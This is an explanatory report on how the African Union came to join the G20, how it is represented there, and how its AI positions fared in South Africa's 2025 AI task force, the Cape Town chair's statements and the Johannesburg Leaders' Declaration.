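# The African Union in the G20 and Artificial Intelligence under South Africa's 2025 Presidency

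## How the African Union joined the G20 and who speaks for it there

The African Union, an organisation of 55 African states, joined the Group of Twenty (G20) in September 2023. South Africa has been a member in its own right since the group began. In 2025 it became the first African country to chair the G20, and it set up a task force on artificial intelligence (AI). The Union had written its rules on who represents it in the G20 only in February 2024.

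### The G20 and its texts

The G20 began in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors. Heads of state and government have met as the G20 since 2008. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. According to the African Union's *G20 Leadership Summit 2025* (2025), they account for about 85% of world output and two-thirds of the world's population. Matanda's *Symbolism to Transformation* (2025) notes that the group has no treaty or permanent secretariat and relies on bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund to carry out what it agrees.

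The G20 has no permanent secretariat, so the country holding its presidency sets the agenda, hosts the meetings and drafts the texts for one year, starting in December. The previous, current and next holders work together as a "troika", which in 2025 meant Brazil, South Africa and the United States. The presidency rotates among five groups of countries, which are only loosely regional (South Africa shares one with India, Russia and Türkiye). The African Union and the European Union belong to none of these groups, so South Africa is the only African member in line for the presidency. Its next turn is some way off, since the United Kingdom follows the United States in 2027 and South Korea follows in 2028, according to allAfrica's *G20 Leaders Announce Plans to Broaden Africa's Role in Group*.

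The G20 works in two tracks. The leaders' personal envoys, or sherpas, run the Sherpa Track, which includes AI. They negotiate most of what the leaders will adopt and oversee working groups on subjects from agriculture to the digital economy. In the Finance Track, finance ministries and central banks deal with debt, taxation and financial regulation.

G20 members decide by consensus, and nothing they adopt is legally binding. The value of a G20 text lies in who has agreed to it. A ministerial declaration requires the agreement of all members at ministerial level. If even one member holds out, the presidency can instead issue a chair's statement in its own name.

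### The Union, its Commission and its development agency

The African Union replaced the Organisation of African Unity in 2002. Its highest organ is the Assembly of heads of state and government, one of whom chairs the Union for a year. The Executive Council of foreign ministers and the Permanent Representatives Committee of ambassadors in Addis Ababa rank below the Assembly.

The African Union Commission, also based in Addis Ababa, is the Union's secretariat and executive, but, as Matanda points out, it cannot make regulations or enforce treaties. Its former chairperson Moussa Faki Mahamat complained of an "iron wall" of national sovereignty around it.

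The African Union Development Agency (AUDA-NEPAD) has a more practical job. In February 2024, the Assembly described the agency's role as coordinating development programmes, executing priority projects, raising money and dealing with outside partners on technical matters, according to the African Union's *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions* (2024). Its work serves Agenda 2063, the Union's fifty-year development plan. AUDA-NEPAD answers to a committee of heads of state, which has its own chair. In February 2026, the Assembly appointed President João Lourenço of Angola as the committee's chair and renewed the mandate of the agency's chief executive, Nardos Bekele-Thomas, according to African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026).

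The Commission prepares the African Union's G20 positions and supplies the negotiator. AUDA-NEPAD has a less direct role. It is first on a list of institutions, including the African Development Bank and the UN Economic Commission for Africa, whose research the Commission is supposed to turn into draft positions.

### From guest to member

Before 2023, the Union attended the G20 as a guest. According to Development Reimagined's *Why the G20 Needs the AU* (2023), the G20 customarily invited the Union's chair and a representative of NEPAD, the development partnership that later became AUDA-NEPAD. Guests could speak, but the G20 did not need their agreement to reach consensus.

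Matanda gives some idea of what African governments disliked about the arrangement. In 2016 the G20 launched an initiative to support industrialisation in Africa and the least developed countries. Three years later, a survey by the UN's industrial development agency found that the intended beneficiaries did not know it existed. Matanda also sees the Compact with Africa, a 2017 scheme to attract private investment, as partly a means for Europe to reduce migration. Critics of this record wanted a representative at the G20 who could speak for the continent, though a seat might not have prevented either outcome.

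The African Union sought full G20 membership for seven years, according to its spokesperson Ebba Kalondo, as reported in JURIST's *G20 announces African Union as new permanent member at India summit*. In September 2022 Macky Sall, the president of Senegal and then the Union's chair, asked the UN General Assembly for a seat on behalf of 1.4 billion Africans. MyJoyOnline's *G20 admits African Union as permanent member* credits Sall with being the first to advocate the idea, which is hard to reconcile with Kalondo's timeline. US President Joe Biden backed the bid that December. In February 2023 the Union's Assembly formally called on all G20 members to support the bid and decided in advance who would represent the Union in the G20 (African Union, 2023).

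India held the G20 presidency in 2023 and had made the concerns of developing countries its theme. Prime Minister Narendra Modi urged the other members to admit the Union. DW's *AU to join G20 as India boosts Global South* (2023) mentions some early reluctance from Australia and Indonesia. On 9 September 2023, at the New Delhi summit, the members agreed unanimously to admit the Union, the first change in the G20's membership since 1999. At the time, six of the Union's 55 states were suspended because juntas ruled them.

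### Two neighbours: the European Union and South Africa

The European Union is the only other regional body in the G20. Its seat is formally like the African Union's, but European institutions can make law for their members in many of the fields the G20 discusses, while African governments have kept that power. In *How Africa organizes itself will make or break AU’s G21 membership*, written while the African Union was still designing its rules, Aggad and Dersso (2024) stress that neither its chair nor its Commission has delegated authority to act for member states on most of a typical G20 agenda. The delegation therefore has to consult member governments before it can state a position with confidence, but G20 drafts move quickly. Africa also has no counterpart to the European Central Bank, which poses a further difficulty in the Finance Track.

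The two unions also send different kinds of representatives. At the 2024 summit in Rio de Janeiro, the European Union was represented by the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission, who may not hold national office. The African Union sent Faki, the head of its Commission, and Mohamed Ould Ghazouani, who was also the serving president of Mauritania. A sitting president brings more personal authority but also has a country to run.

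South Africa holds its own G20 seat, separate from the African Union's. France, Germany and Italy also sit in the G20 alongside the European Union, but South Africa is the only African state with a seat. When it was the only African member, South Africa had no mandate to represent the continent and was wary, as Matanda puts it, of appearing dominant.

The Union's member governments saw a risk that South Africa and the Union would take different positions in the G20. In February 2024, the Executive Council urged South Africa, the Union and any African countries attending as guests to coordinate, in the African Union's *Decision on the Report on the Modalities of Participation and Priorities* (2024). It also invited South Africa's sherpa to brief the ambassadors in Addis Ababa. South Africa remained free to take its own positions. A year later, South Africa's foreign minister told the Executive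 Council that the two sides had aligned their priorities in meetings in Brazil, in online sessions and during a two-day visit by the Union's sherpa in October 2024, according to a speech in BRICS Africa Channel's *South Africa’s G20 Presidency*. The Union's seat has since become more important because the United States left South Africa out of the 2026 meetings.

### Who attends which meeting

On 17–18 February 2024, the Assembly set the rules for who represents the African Union in the G20. At every level, the rules pair a politician from a member state with a Commission official.

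| G20 meeting | Who leads for the Union | Who assists |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | Chairperson of the Union, a serving head of state | Chairperson of the Commission |
| Foreign ministers | Chairperson of the Executive Council | Chairperson of the Commission |
| Other ministers, by subject | Chairperson of the relevant Specialised Technical Committee | Commissioner for that subject |
| Finance ministers and central bank governors | Chairperson of the finance committee | Commissioner for economic development and trade |

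The Specialised Technical Committees are standing groups of African ministers, one for each policy area. A G20 ministerial meeting on AI falls in the third row of the table, so a committee chair leads the Union's delegation. That minister need not come from the country that chairs the Union.

The sherpa, whom the chairperson of the Commission appoints, handles most of the bargaining, which takes place between such meetings. The sherpa plans the agenda with the other sherpas and negotiates the Leaders' Declaration, the text that the heads of state adopt at the summit. The sherpa also has to collect common positions from the Commission and the member states "well ahead of each G20 meeting", and to gather reports from everyone who has attended one. The chair of the Union appoints a deputy, the sous-sherpa, who stands in for the sherpa and keeps the chair informed.

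According to Aggad and Dersso, the proposal under discussion in early 2024 was for the country chairing the Union to name the sherpa and for the Commission to supply the deputy. They liked that this would make a politician answerable for the part of the process where the real negotiating happens. But they worried about continuity and suggested that each sherpa work alongside the next one. The Assembly reversed the roles, giving the post of sherpa to the Commission. Some observers had expected Mauritania's economy minister to get it, but it went to Albert Muchanga, then the Commission's commissioner for economic development and trade.

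The ministers who represent the Union are supposed to draft common positions through their technical committee and submit them to the Executive Council for consideration before the delegation presents them to the G20. The Assembly meets each February, so it delegated G20 business to the Executive Council's July session and allowed for extraordinary sessions when necessary. For leaders' summits, the Commission's chairperson proposes positions to the Assembly, and the Union's chair reports back the following February.

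The African Development Bank and the African Export-Import Bank pledged the initial funds, and the Assembly decided to seek the rest from the Union's regular budget and from grants by African financial institutions and "other key development partners". Aggad and Dersso had wanted the funding to come from within the continent as far as possible, to keep the African agenda independent.

### A new chair every year

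Angola's president, Lourenço, chaired the Union from February 2025, so his foreign minister, Téte António, chaired the Executive Council. The African Union (2025) reported that António led its delegation when the G20's foreign ministers met in Johannesburg that month, with Muchanga as sherpa and Sara Silva, an Angolan foreign ministry director, as sous-sherpa. President Évariste Ndayishimiye of Burundi took over as chair of the Union a year later.

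A G20 presidency begins in December, but the Union changes its chair in February, so a new team takes over after the agenda is fixed and the working groups have started. The 2026 handover took even longer. In late April, at an African Union retreat in Equatorial Guinea to prepare for the American presidency, Silva still appeared as sous-sherpa and Burundi's Willy Nyamitwe as the incoming one. Silva asked the member states to preserve institutional memory. The sherpa had also changed by then, with Francisca Tatchouop Belobe holding both of Muchanga's posts. Because the sherpa sits in the Commission, the post does not change hands with the chair each year, but it can when the Commission changes.

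Even a settled team would struggle with the volume of work. The Union's own list for 2025 has 22 working groups, many of which meet in parallel. The list puts them all under the Sherpa Track, though seven, such as those on taxation and infrastructure, belong to the Finance Track. According to Alfaro-Pelico (2026), in *How the African Union Is Navigating the United States’ G20 Presidency*, the view at the retreat was that the Union has positions but lacks the technical staff to defend them line by line in several rooms at once. Its G20 coordination unit was not yet permanent, and without a permanent unit Alfaro-Pelico expects "the same scramble" at the start of every presidency.

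Speaking for 55 governments also limits what the delegation can say. The Wilson Center's *Africa's Bargaining Chip to the G20* doubts that the continent's poorest countries will easily find common ground with economies such as Nigeria and South Africa. A position they all accept is likely to be too broad to be of much use when negotiators are arguing over a clause.

The Assembly had promised to review its rules after one year of membership. In April 2026 the Union's press office still described that review as yet to happen. In February 2026 the African Union (2026) limited each summit of its leaders to three strategic issues, but included the G20 on the short list from which they may choose.

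### Priorities without AI

In its press releases the Union announces "six key priorities" for its first three years in the G20, and then lists seven:

- faster implementation of Agenda 2063
- reform of the international financial institutions
- higher agricultural output
- a just energy transition
- trade and investment for the African Continental Free Trade Area
- better credit ratings for African states
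- investment in vaccine manufacturing and pandemic response

In February 2024, the African Union's Executive Council adopted preliminary priorities under six headings, with credit ratings as part of trade and investment, and asked for a review after one year. The Assembly's decision, adopted a few days later, has "preliminary priorities" in its title but lists none in its text. The three-year term appears in neither decision.

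None of these lists includes AI, and the Executive Council's decision has no heading for digital policy, although it covers matters as specific as debt-for-nature swaps and a UN tax convention. This is partly because the Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy, the Union's AI policy, only in July 2024, five months after it had drawn up its G20 priorities. That timing does not explain why the press office was still issuing the same list in April 2026. At the retreat that month, the Commission's director general, Fathallah Sijilmassi, named digital transformation among Africa's priorities for the G20, so officials may now have broader priorities than the list shows. In 2025, however, the Union had no G20 mandate of its own on AI, and South Africa put the subject on the agenda.

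## The AI task force: its plan, its meetings and the failure to agree a ministerial declaration

AI was already on the G20's agenda when South Africa took over the presidency. In 2019, under Japan's presidency, members adopted the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text that drew on a recommendation by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), according to *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by the research group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The New Delhi Leaders' Declaration of 2023 included a passage on using AI responsibly. The G20 ministerial declaration (2024), which digital economy ministers agreed in Maceió, Brazil, that September, had AI as one of its four subjects. Most of this work took place in the Digital Economy Working Group, the standing G20 group on digital policy.

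### The plan

South Africa wanted a body with a wider reach than the Digital Economy Working Group, which belongs only to the Sherpa Track. In its concept note, which set out its plans for the year, the G20 South Africa Presidency (2025) announced three temporary task forces, on inclusive growth, food security and AI. They were to bring together people from different working groups and from both the Sherpa and Finance Tracks.

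Timcke's *G20 Task Force 3* reproduces the passage on AI, in which South Africa argued that AI policy was moving from principles to implementation and that the G20 should help work out the best response. South Africa also wanted to draw attention to the obstacles developing countries face, such as poor access to digital infrastructure, a shortage of skilled people, weak regulation and the concentration of the AI market. It warned that the global South could otherwise end up supplying data and cheap digital labour while importing the finished products.

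The concept note listed four deliverables:

- an "AI for Africa" initiative to speed up the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, with voluntary contributions from G20 members and companies
- a Technology Policy Assistance Facility to help governments write AI strategies, policies and laws
- two high-level workshops, one on data governance and one on ethical uses of AI for sustainable development
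- a high-level statement on AI, data governance and innovation, which would bring in results from other working groups

Only the statement needed every member's agreement, and South Africa could produce the rest with any willing partners. But the statement was also supposed to commit the G20 to developing and spreading ethical, accessible and resource-efficient AI, which a chair's statement could not do.

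### The meetings

South Africa's Department of Communications and Digital Technologies ran both the task force and the working group. Alfred Mashishi, a deputy director-general of the department, chaired the task force's first meeting, held online on 25 and 26 February 2025. By then South Africa had added a workshop on AI in science, bringing the number planned to three. According to the report on CAIDP's page, all G20 members, which would include the United States, welcomed the new task force.

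The second meeting was held in Gqeberha, in the Eastern Cape. Solly Malatsi, the communications minister, opened the task force and the working group together on 7 April, according to SAnews' *SA advocates for linguistic equity in AI at G20* (2025). In *Second meeting of the Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi asked members to share their approaches to regulation and their standards for AI safety. In *G20 Task Force on AI, Data, Governance, and Innovation for Sustainable Development*, the deputy minister, Gungubele, cited the United States, China, Britain and India as examples to follow. Four months into the twelve-month presidency, the delegates were still discussing the task force's terms of reference.

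At the task force's third meeting, in Limpopo province, Gungubele described a larger role for it (*3rd meeting of G20 task force on AI, data, governance and innovation*). He said it was now the "nerve centre" for following how every G20 working group dealt with AI. It would map the sectors where AI mattered most, identify where they needed new policy and try to keep the wording on AI consistent across all G20 texts. It would "coordinate, track, and advise" without taking over the other groups' work. His one example was a hackathon on AI in travel, which the tourism working group had proposed and the communications department supported.

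The final text reflects little of the tracking. According to the concept note, the statement would draw on other groups' work on AI in employment, education, agriculture, finance and several other fields. But the only working group mentioned in the task force chair's statement is the Digital Economy Working Group.

The division of labour between those two was never very clear. The working group kept AI as the last of its four priorities, as the G20 South Africa Presidency's *Digital Economy Working Group (DEWG)* shows. The two bodies shared a minister, a department and several of their knowledge partners, the outside organisations that supplied papers and workshops. The main papers on AI and data were these:

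| Paper | Who wrote it | For which body |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities for data governance | African Union, UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, Research ICT Africa | AI task force |
| Toolkit on data governance | UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | AI task force |
| Brief on training public officials | UNESCO | AI task force |
| Toolkit on AI and inequality | UNESCO | Digital Economy Working Group |
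| Work on deepfakes, information integrity and researchers' access to data | Research ICT Africa | Digital Economy Working Group |

Research ICT Africa, a think tank, worked with the department throughout the year, with support from Britain's foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre. It calls itself the working group's only African knowledge partner in *RIA responds to G20 issue statements*, though the group also thanks the University of Pretoria and the African Development Bank in its final text.

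### The negotiation in Cape Town

The working group held its last meeting in Cape Town from 22 to 25 September 2025. Delegates had four days to go through a draft ministerial declaration paragraph by paragraph. The fullest account of the meeting is Research ICT Africa's *Building camels, not horses*, written by people who had contributed to the draft and wanted it to succeed.

The United States did not attend in person. In a virtual statement at the start of the meeting, it said that it disagreed with substantial parts of the text and saw little value in negotiating line by line. It recommended that South Africa issue the text as a chair's statement. The other delegations continued negotiating, and by the end of the meeting everyone present had accepted a version.

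The ministers met on 29 September, and there the US representative rejected the agreed text. South Africa then issued it as a chair's statement.

According to Research ICT Africa, the original draft declaration had stronger language on marginalised communities, human rights and the representation of the global South. Delegates weakened much of it to try to reach a consensus, often by reusing phrases from earlier presidencies. When they failed to agree, there was no opportunity to restore the stronger language.

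In *Opening address G20 Digital Economy Working Group*, Malatsi did not mention the refusal and spoke of frameworks "we have agreed upon". The published text, the G20's *Digital Economy Working Group* (2025), still contains a stray note from the European Union about mismatched annexes. South Africa seems to have released the negotiated draft after changing little more than the grammatical subject, from "we" to "the meeting".

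Much less is on record about the task force's text than about the working group's. The task force's ministers met the next day, 30 September, and their meeting's text was also a chair's statement. South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, already called it that in its remarks to the meeting, so South Africa had evidently given up on a declaration by then. The G20 presidency's list of its successes (2025), which South Africa's foreign ministry issued in November, also includes the task force among the bodies that ended with chair's statements, but neither document explains why there was no declaration.

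The American refusal the day before is the most likely explanation. The task force's statement included the working group's statement as an annex and shared some of its wording, so a government that had rejected one would have struggled to accept the other. Other governments may also have objected. Research ICT Africa blames "key G20 Member States", in the plural, for a "collapsed compromise", but doesn't name them.

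The text also shows signs of late editing. The South Centre praised it for recognising the need for "equal participation of all nations" in shaping AI, but the published version has "meaningful participation". The South Centre may have been paraphrasing, or someone may have softened the phrase.

Other ministerial meetings also ended without an agreed declaration. According to the foreign ministry's list, twelve ended in chair's statements and nine produced negotiated texts, including those on labour, tourism and food security. In November the United States also blocked a joint text on health, according to Health Policy Watch's *US Blocking Consensus on G20 Health Ministers’ Statement*. On energy, South Africa compromised by naming the 17 members that endorsed its summary, but the AI statement does not list any supporters.

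### The American reasons

Research ICT Africa does not record which passages the United States objected to. But on 24 September, while delegates in Cape Town were still editing, the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI globally, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. In a statement at the UN that year, the United States called such efforts counterproductive and argued that AI governance must respect national sovereignty, but offered to work with other countries on innovation. Kratsios also described social equity, climate "catastrophism" and existential risk from AI as ideological fixations, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

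The Cape Town texts contained much that the United States had rejected elsewhere. Both welcomed UN resolutions on AI and supported "global AI governance" with a meaningful role for developing countries. The working group's text opened with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. ESG Today's *U.S. Rejects UN Sustainable Development Goals* reported that an American diplomat had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" these goals. The two sides were closer on sovereignty, since the task force's statement upheld each jurisdiction's right to regulate.

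The United States gave a broader reason in November, in a diplomatic note quoted in New Vision's *South Africa rejects US opposition to G20*. The embassy wrote that South Africa's priorities "run counter to U.S. policy views" and that Washington could not support consensus on any document negotiated under South Africa's presidency. If that was already the policy in September, no redrafting of the AI text would have won US support. The United States did not object in principle to G20 texts on AI, since G20 ministers agreed one in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, under its own presidency in 2026.

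### What the chair's statement contains

The task force's statement, the G20's *AI Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance and Innovation* (2025), mostly reports what "the meeting" recognised, supported or encouraged. The word "we" remains in a few places, presumably from a draft intended as a joint declaration.

The statement's firmest sentence on regulation affirms that each jurisdiction may make its own rules for AI, as long as it respects international law. This suits both the European Union, which has a comprehensive AI law, and governments that want very few rules. The meeting also reaffirmed a "risk-based" approach, which usually means stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. The statement doesn't set out categories of risk, so each government can decide what this approach requires.

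The meeting supported using AI to improve public services and make government more efficient, with respect for human rights, transparency and accountability. It said civil servants would need digital skills as well as knowledge of their field. It also encouraged research cooperation on computing infrastructure, datasets, training and funding, while keeping research secure. It said open-source software and shared data could help local AI development, provided their owners made them available voluntarily.

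The passage on deepfakes describes a workshop where participants considered better ways to detect false content and how AI applications and social media platforms could watermark or label it. The working group's statement has almost the same passage, but with "the G20 members" taking part instead of the task force's "some G20 members".

The section on languages is more specific, calling for high-quality datasets in indigenous and local languages, respect for local ownership, and fair pay for those who supply the material. The remaining sections cover data governance, Africa, and UNESCO's policy facility.

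The task force's statement omits two of the concept note's concerns, the concentration of the AI market and the effect of AI on jobs. It also omits the conditions of people who label data and moderate content, an issue Research ICT Africa had worked on with South Africa.

The statement contains very little on safety. It repeatedly describes desirable AI as "safe, secure and trustworthy", but it has no section on safety and no definition of it. The annexed working group statement goes somewhat further. The meeting committed there to address algorithmic bias and promote human oversight, in part by encouraging experts to develop ways of evaluating and auditing AI systems throughout their use. That could eventually lead to useful tests, but the text names no body to develop them and gives no deadline.

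Neither statement sets tests or duties for developers of advanced models or mentions existential risk, one of Kratsios's targets.

### The Johannesburg summit

President Donald Trump kept American officials away from the leaders' summit on 22 and 23 November. His stated reason was a widely discredited allegation that South Africa's government persecutes the country's white minority, according to Cyprus Mail's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott opposition* (2025). He had also rejected the host's agenda on clean energy, debt and adaptation to climate change, according to Creamer Media's *South Africa judges G20 summit a triumph of multilateralism despite US no-show* (2025).

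In the embassy's note, which arrived the weekend before the summit, the United States opposed any document presented as a G20 consensus without American agreement, and said it would accept only a chair's statement. Fabricius (2025) thought a declaration increasingly unlikely, and noted that every G20 summit since 2008 had produced one. South Africa refused to back down. Chrispin Phiri, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that the United States had lost its say over the outcome by staying away, and that "coercion by absentia" would paralyse institutions (Beijing Review, 2025).

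Fabricius (2025) reports that the sherpas began their final talks on Sunday 16 November and agreed on a text at 8.30 on Friday morning, after negotiating through the night. Argentina withdrew at the last minute and did not endorse the text, according to Creamer Media's *G20 summit in South Africa adopts declaration despite US boycott opposition* (2025). But it did not try to stop the others from issuing a declaration without it. The leaders adopted the text on the first day of the summit. The White House accused President Cyril Ramaphosa of pushing it through over "consistent and robust US objections", according to Business Day's *White House says South Africa undermines G20’s founding principles* (2025).

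The Leaders' Declaration was therefore adopted in a weaker sense than usual. It opens with "We, Leaders of the G20", but at most 19 of the 21 members supported it. The text mentions neither the American nor the Argentine position, and its conclusion reaffirms that the G20 works by consensus. The group has no treaty, so no written rule settles whether an absent member can block a consensus. South Africa decided that an absent member could not, and the United States never accepted this.

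South Africa had given way to the same American demand in September. On that occasion, a US representative took part in the ministers' meeting and refused the text there, so South Africa could not argue that Washington had given up its say. The stakes were also higher in November. The Institute for Security Studies notes that a chair's statement would have been a weaker outcome for the first G20 summit held in Africa.

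The first two of the four paragraphs on AI in the G20 Leaders' Declaration (2025) are general. In the first, the leaders welcomed the task force's work and commended South Africa's leadership. They did not endorse the statement by the task force's chair, so its passages on deepfakes, languages and the right to regulate gained no new authority.

In the second paragraph, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles, recalled the New Delhi and Rio de Janeiro declarations and promised to promote international cooperation on AI. They recognised a role for the UN "alongside other relevant existing fora". Safety is one of a dozen matters, including regulation and human oversight, that they said "must be addressed", but they did not say by whom or how. The other two paragraphs concern UNESCO's policy facility and AI in Africa. In a sentence outside this section, the leaders supported using AI in the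 financial sector and reducing its risks.

Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argues that the declaration shows growing agreement to treat AI as a means of inclusive development, and warns that the United States could be left out. The general paragraphs are weak evidence of such agreement, because they mostly restate what the G20 had said under earlier presidencies and no government had to change its policy to endorse them.

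## How African Union positions entered the G20 texts

The Leaders' Declaration has one paragraph on AI in Africa. In it, the leaders welcomed the AI for Africa Initiative, a voluntary platform for cooperation between the G20 and the African Union, and encouraged wider access to computing power, training and data. The Union had asked for most of this in 2024, before South Africa took over the presidency, but the declaration's wording is somewhat weaker than the Union's requests.

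### What the Union asked for

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five aims: to use AI in fields such as farming, health and education, to build the necessary infrastructure and skills, to limit the risks, to attract investment, and to cooperate within Africa and abroad. It runs from 2025 to 2030, and the first two years are mostly for governance, national strategies and fundraising.

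Much of the strategy concerns what African governments should do themselves, and only a few lines make requests of outsiders. The Union asked development partners to help its member states build "datasets, compute capabilities, skills and research and innovation capabilities", and asked companies for much the same. Compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI systems, was especially scarce. In 2023 Africa had about 15% of the world's population but 1.8% of its large data centres.

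The strategy also recommends using the Union's G20 membership to form partnerships on AI and narrow the gap with other regions. This recommendation gave officials a reason to raise AI in the G20, although it was not on the Union's list of G20 priorities.

On data, the strategy relies on the AU Data Policy Framework, which AfriSIG (2025), a school on internet governance, dates to 2022. The framework gives African governments common principles for collecting, managing and sharing data while respecting privacy. In the strategy, the Union complained that a handful of companies had access to most of the data on Africans, while African researchers and start-ups could not access much of the data held by local institutions. It wanted governments to open up more public data and create national and regional data pools.

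The Union's first statement on AI under South Africa's presidency was much less specific. In February 2025 Téte António, Angola's foreign minister, told the G20's foreign ministers that the task force's planned deliverables were closely linked to Africa's priorities, and welcomed the proposed Technology Policy Assistance Facility. He also called on all G20 members to join the Compact with Africa, but the African Union's summary of the speech records no request on AI, only support for South Africa's plans.

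Commission officials went into more detail in May, at a conference in Addis Ababa with participants from over 40 African countries. According to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025), Selma Malika Haddadi, the Commission's deputy chairperson, said Africa had just 1% of the world's AI compute. She called for regional computing hubs and data centres that run on renewable energy. Lerato Mataboge, the commissioner for infrastructure and energy, identified gaps in digital infrastructure, skills, high-quality datasets and funding. She also warned that Africa had only 3% of the world's AI talent and was still losing people to other regions.

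Haddadi spoke again on 30 September, at an AI for Africa summit in Cape Town on the day the task force's ministers met there. Her *Keynote Statement* described digital sovereignty as investing in connectivity and computing power, "safeguarding our data as a strategic asset" and owning more intellectual property. She added that it meant entering partnerships "from a position of strength", not isolation. She told the ministers that the Union, as a full member, was responsible for "co-authoring outcomes". The speech came too late to influence the chair's statement, on which the South Centre commented the same day, but it helps explain what the Union meant by sovereignty.

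### Compute, skills, datasets, money and sovereignty

South Africa's concept note came out in late 2024, between the Union's strategy and the negotiated texts. The wording on the Union's main concerns developed as follows:

| | Union's strategy | Concept note | Chair's statement | Leaders' Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Help to build "compute capabilities" | Gaps in "digital and computer infrastructure" | "We will promote access to computing power" | "We encourage the promotion of access to computing power" |
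| Skills | Training, and policies to keep talent in Africa | "Talent cultivation" and capacity building | "AI talent and training" | Same words, weaker verb |
| Datasets | "High quality, diverse, inclusive and locally produced" | Not among the gaps the initiative would address | "High quality and representative datasets" | Same words, weaker verb |
| Money | Mainly African investment, with foreign support | "Voluntary and in-kind commitments" from G20 members and companies | "Voluntary contributions of technical and financial resources" | Unchanged |
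| Sovereign AI capabilities | Built on African investment | No mention | "Africa-centric sovereign AI capabilities", built on partnerships | Unchanged |

The sentence on compute was weakened the most between September and November. The September text promised to promote access, but in November the leaders only encouraged promoting it, without naming who should do so. The September promise carried less weight than it appears to, however, because it was in a chair's statement, whereas most G20 members supported the leaders' sentence.

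An earlier change may matter more. The Union wanted help to build computing capacity, while both G20 texts refer to access, which a government could get by renting capacity from a foreign cloud company. In its strategy, the Union had called that unsatisfactory because poor bandwidth and data sovereignty rules make it difficult for African researchers to use computers abroad. The G20 sentence also lists "infrastructure" separately, which leaves room for building data centres in Africa.

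The G20 texts included the African Union's position on skills training but left out its concern with keeping trained people on the continent. South Africa had also wanted the initiative to address employment, which neither later passage on Africa mentions.

Datasets were a gain for the Union, which had asked for them in its strategy and again in May. South Africa had not originally included them among the gaps it wanted the initiative to fill. The wording of the chair's statement also resembles that of the strategy. The Union had described datasets, compute and skills as capabilities that "underpin AI development and adoption", and the statement calls them "key building blocks for AI development and adoption in Africa".

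The resemblance suggests that whoever drafted the passage knew the strategy, but both may draw on a common source. UNESCO gave technical support for the strategy and also supported a paper on "enabling resources" for AI that ministers attached to their 2024 declaration under Brazil's presidency.

The concept note named G20 members and companies as the expected contributors, with support from organisations such as UNESCO and the World Bank. The later texts encourage contributions without naming any contributor, but they explicitly mention financial resources, which the concept note did not.

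The phrase "sovereign AI capabilities" is the best evidence that the Union's own language reached the leaders. It appears in the strategy but not in the concept note's passage on AI. The strategy's foreword also uses "Africa-centric". The leaders adopted the chair's sentence word for word.

However, the phrase had changed its meaning by then. According to the African Union strategy, AI development in Africa "should primarily rely on" investment by African governments and companies, so that the continent would have sovereign capabilities. The G20 texts base those capabilities on "long-term partnerships" and on investment that creates lasting value in Africa. A foreign company building a data centre in Nairobi could say it was doing that. Haddadi's definition of sovereignty might also allow it, if the African side had enough bargaining power. The G20 passage doesn't oblige anyone to invest,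 so TechCabal's *Africa at the centre* (2025) is generous in describing it as a move from talk of inclusion towards "frameworks of action and infrastructure".

### The missing strategy

South Africa had planned the AI for Africa Initiative to speed up the Continental AI Strategy. According to the concept note, as Timcke reproduces it, South Africa also hoped to win development partners' support for the strategy. António linked the initiative and the strategy in February. At the task force's meeting in Limpopo, Gungubele told delegates that the presidency's priorities had to draw on African frameworks, including the strategy.

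Yet neither the chair's statement nor the declaration's AI section names it. The chair's statement refers only to "Africa's efforts to advance AI initiatives".

Other African references disappeared between September and November. The chair's statement connected AI with Agenda 2063 and the African Continental Free Trade Area, but the declaration's AI section mentions neither. The chair's statement also credited the Union with developing the initiative "in collaboration with the South African G20 Presidency". The G20 declaration states that the initiative "was developed as a voluntary platform" but does not identify who developed it. The leaders merely "note" the policy assistance facility, which António and the task force had welcomed. However, they "welcome" the initiative's launch, whereas the task force had only "acknowledged" the initiative.

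Some of this is probably shortening, since the leaders had only four paragraphs for AI. But the chair's statement had room to mention an event organised by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), so lack of space doesn't explain why it omits the strategy.

G20 leaders did name the Union's agricultural programme. In the declaration's section on food, they supported implementing it, including its strategy and action plan. Higher agricultural output was one of the Union's official G20 priorities, and the food ministers had negotiated an agreed text. AI was not one of those priorities, and there was no agreed ministerial text on it. This may explain why the declaration named the agricultural programme but not the AI strategy, although the published texts do not show who left the AI strategy out.

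If the declaration had endorsed the strategy, the Union could have used the endorsement to ask donors to support fifteen areas of action on a fixed timetable. Instead, the declaration only lists the inputs needed for AI.

### Data governance

South Africa started with an ambitious position on data. In the concept note, it criticised an "individualistic, exploitative model of data ownership" and wanted to replace it with collaboration, "community control" and a fairer distribution of the value of data. The Union's strategy relies more on governments, through national data policies, common standards for sharing and regional data pools.

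The Union's most direct contribution to the task force was the paper on data governance priorities that it wrote with Research ICT Africa and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Research ICT Africa counts the Union among the presidency's knowledge partners, so the Union both supplied material for the negotiations and took part in them as a member. The chair's statement thanks the other two organizations as knowledge partners, but not the Union.

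The ministers only "noted" the paper at their meeting. The G20 statement refers to the paper as an annex, but the published annex is a short account of a workshop, the paper and a UNESCO toolkit. This account describes the paper's purpose as helping countries to frame "approaches for trustworthy data and AI governance", and does not separate the paper's recommendations from what workshop participants said.

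Several ideas in the annex match the Union's strategy. Both texts support regional data pools, more data in local languages, and data sharing by public and private bodies. The Union had wanted financial and technical help from companies that profit from African users' data, and the annex encourages technology companies to contribute to national AI projects, "including where they extract data value".

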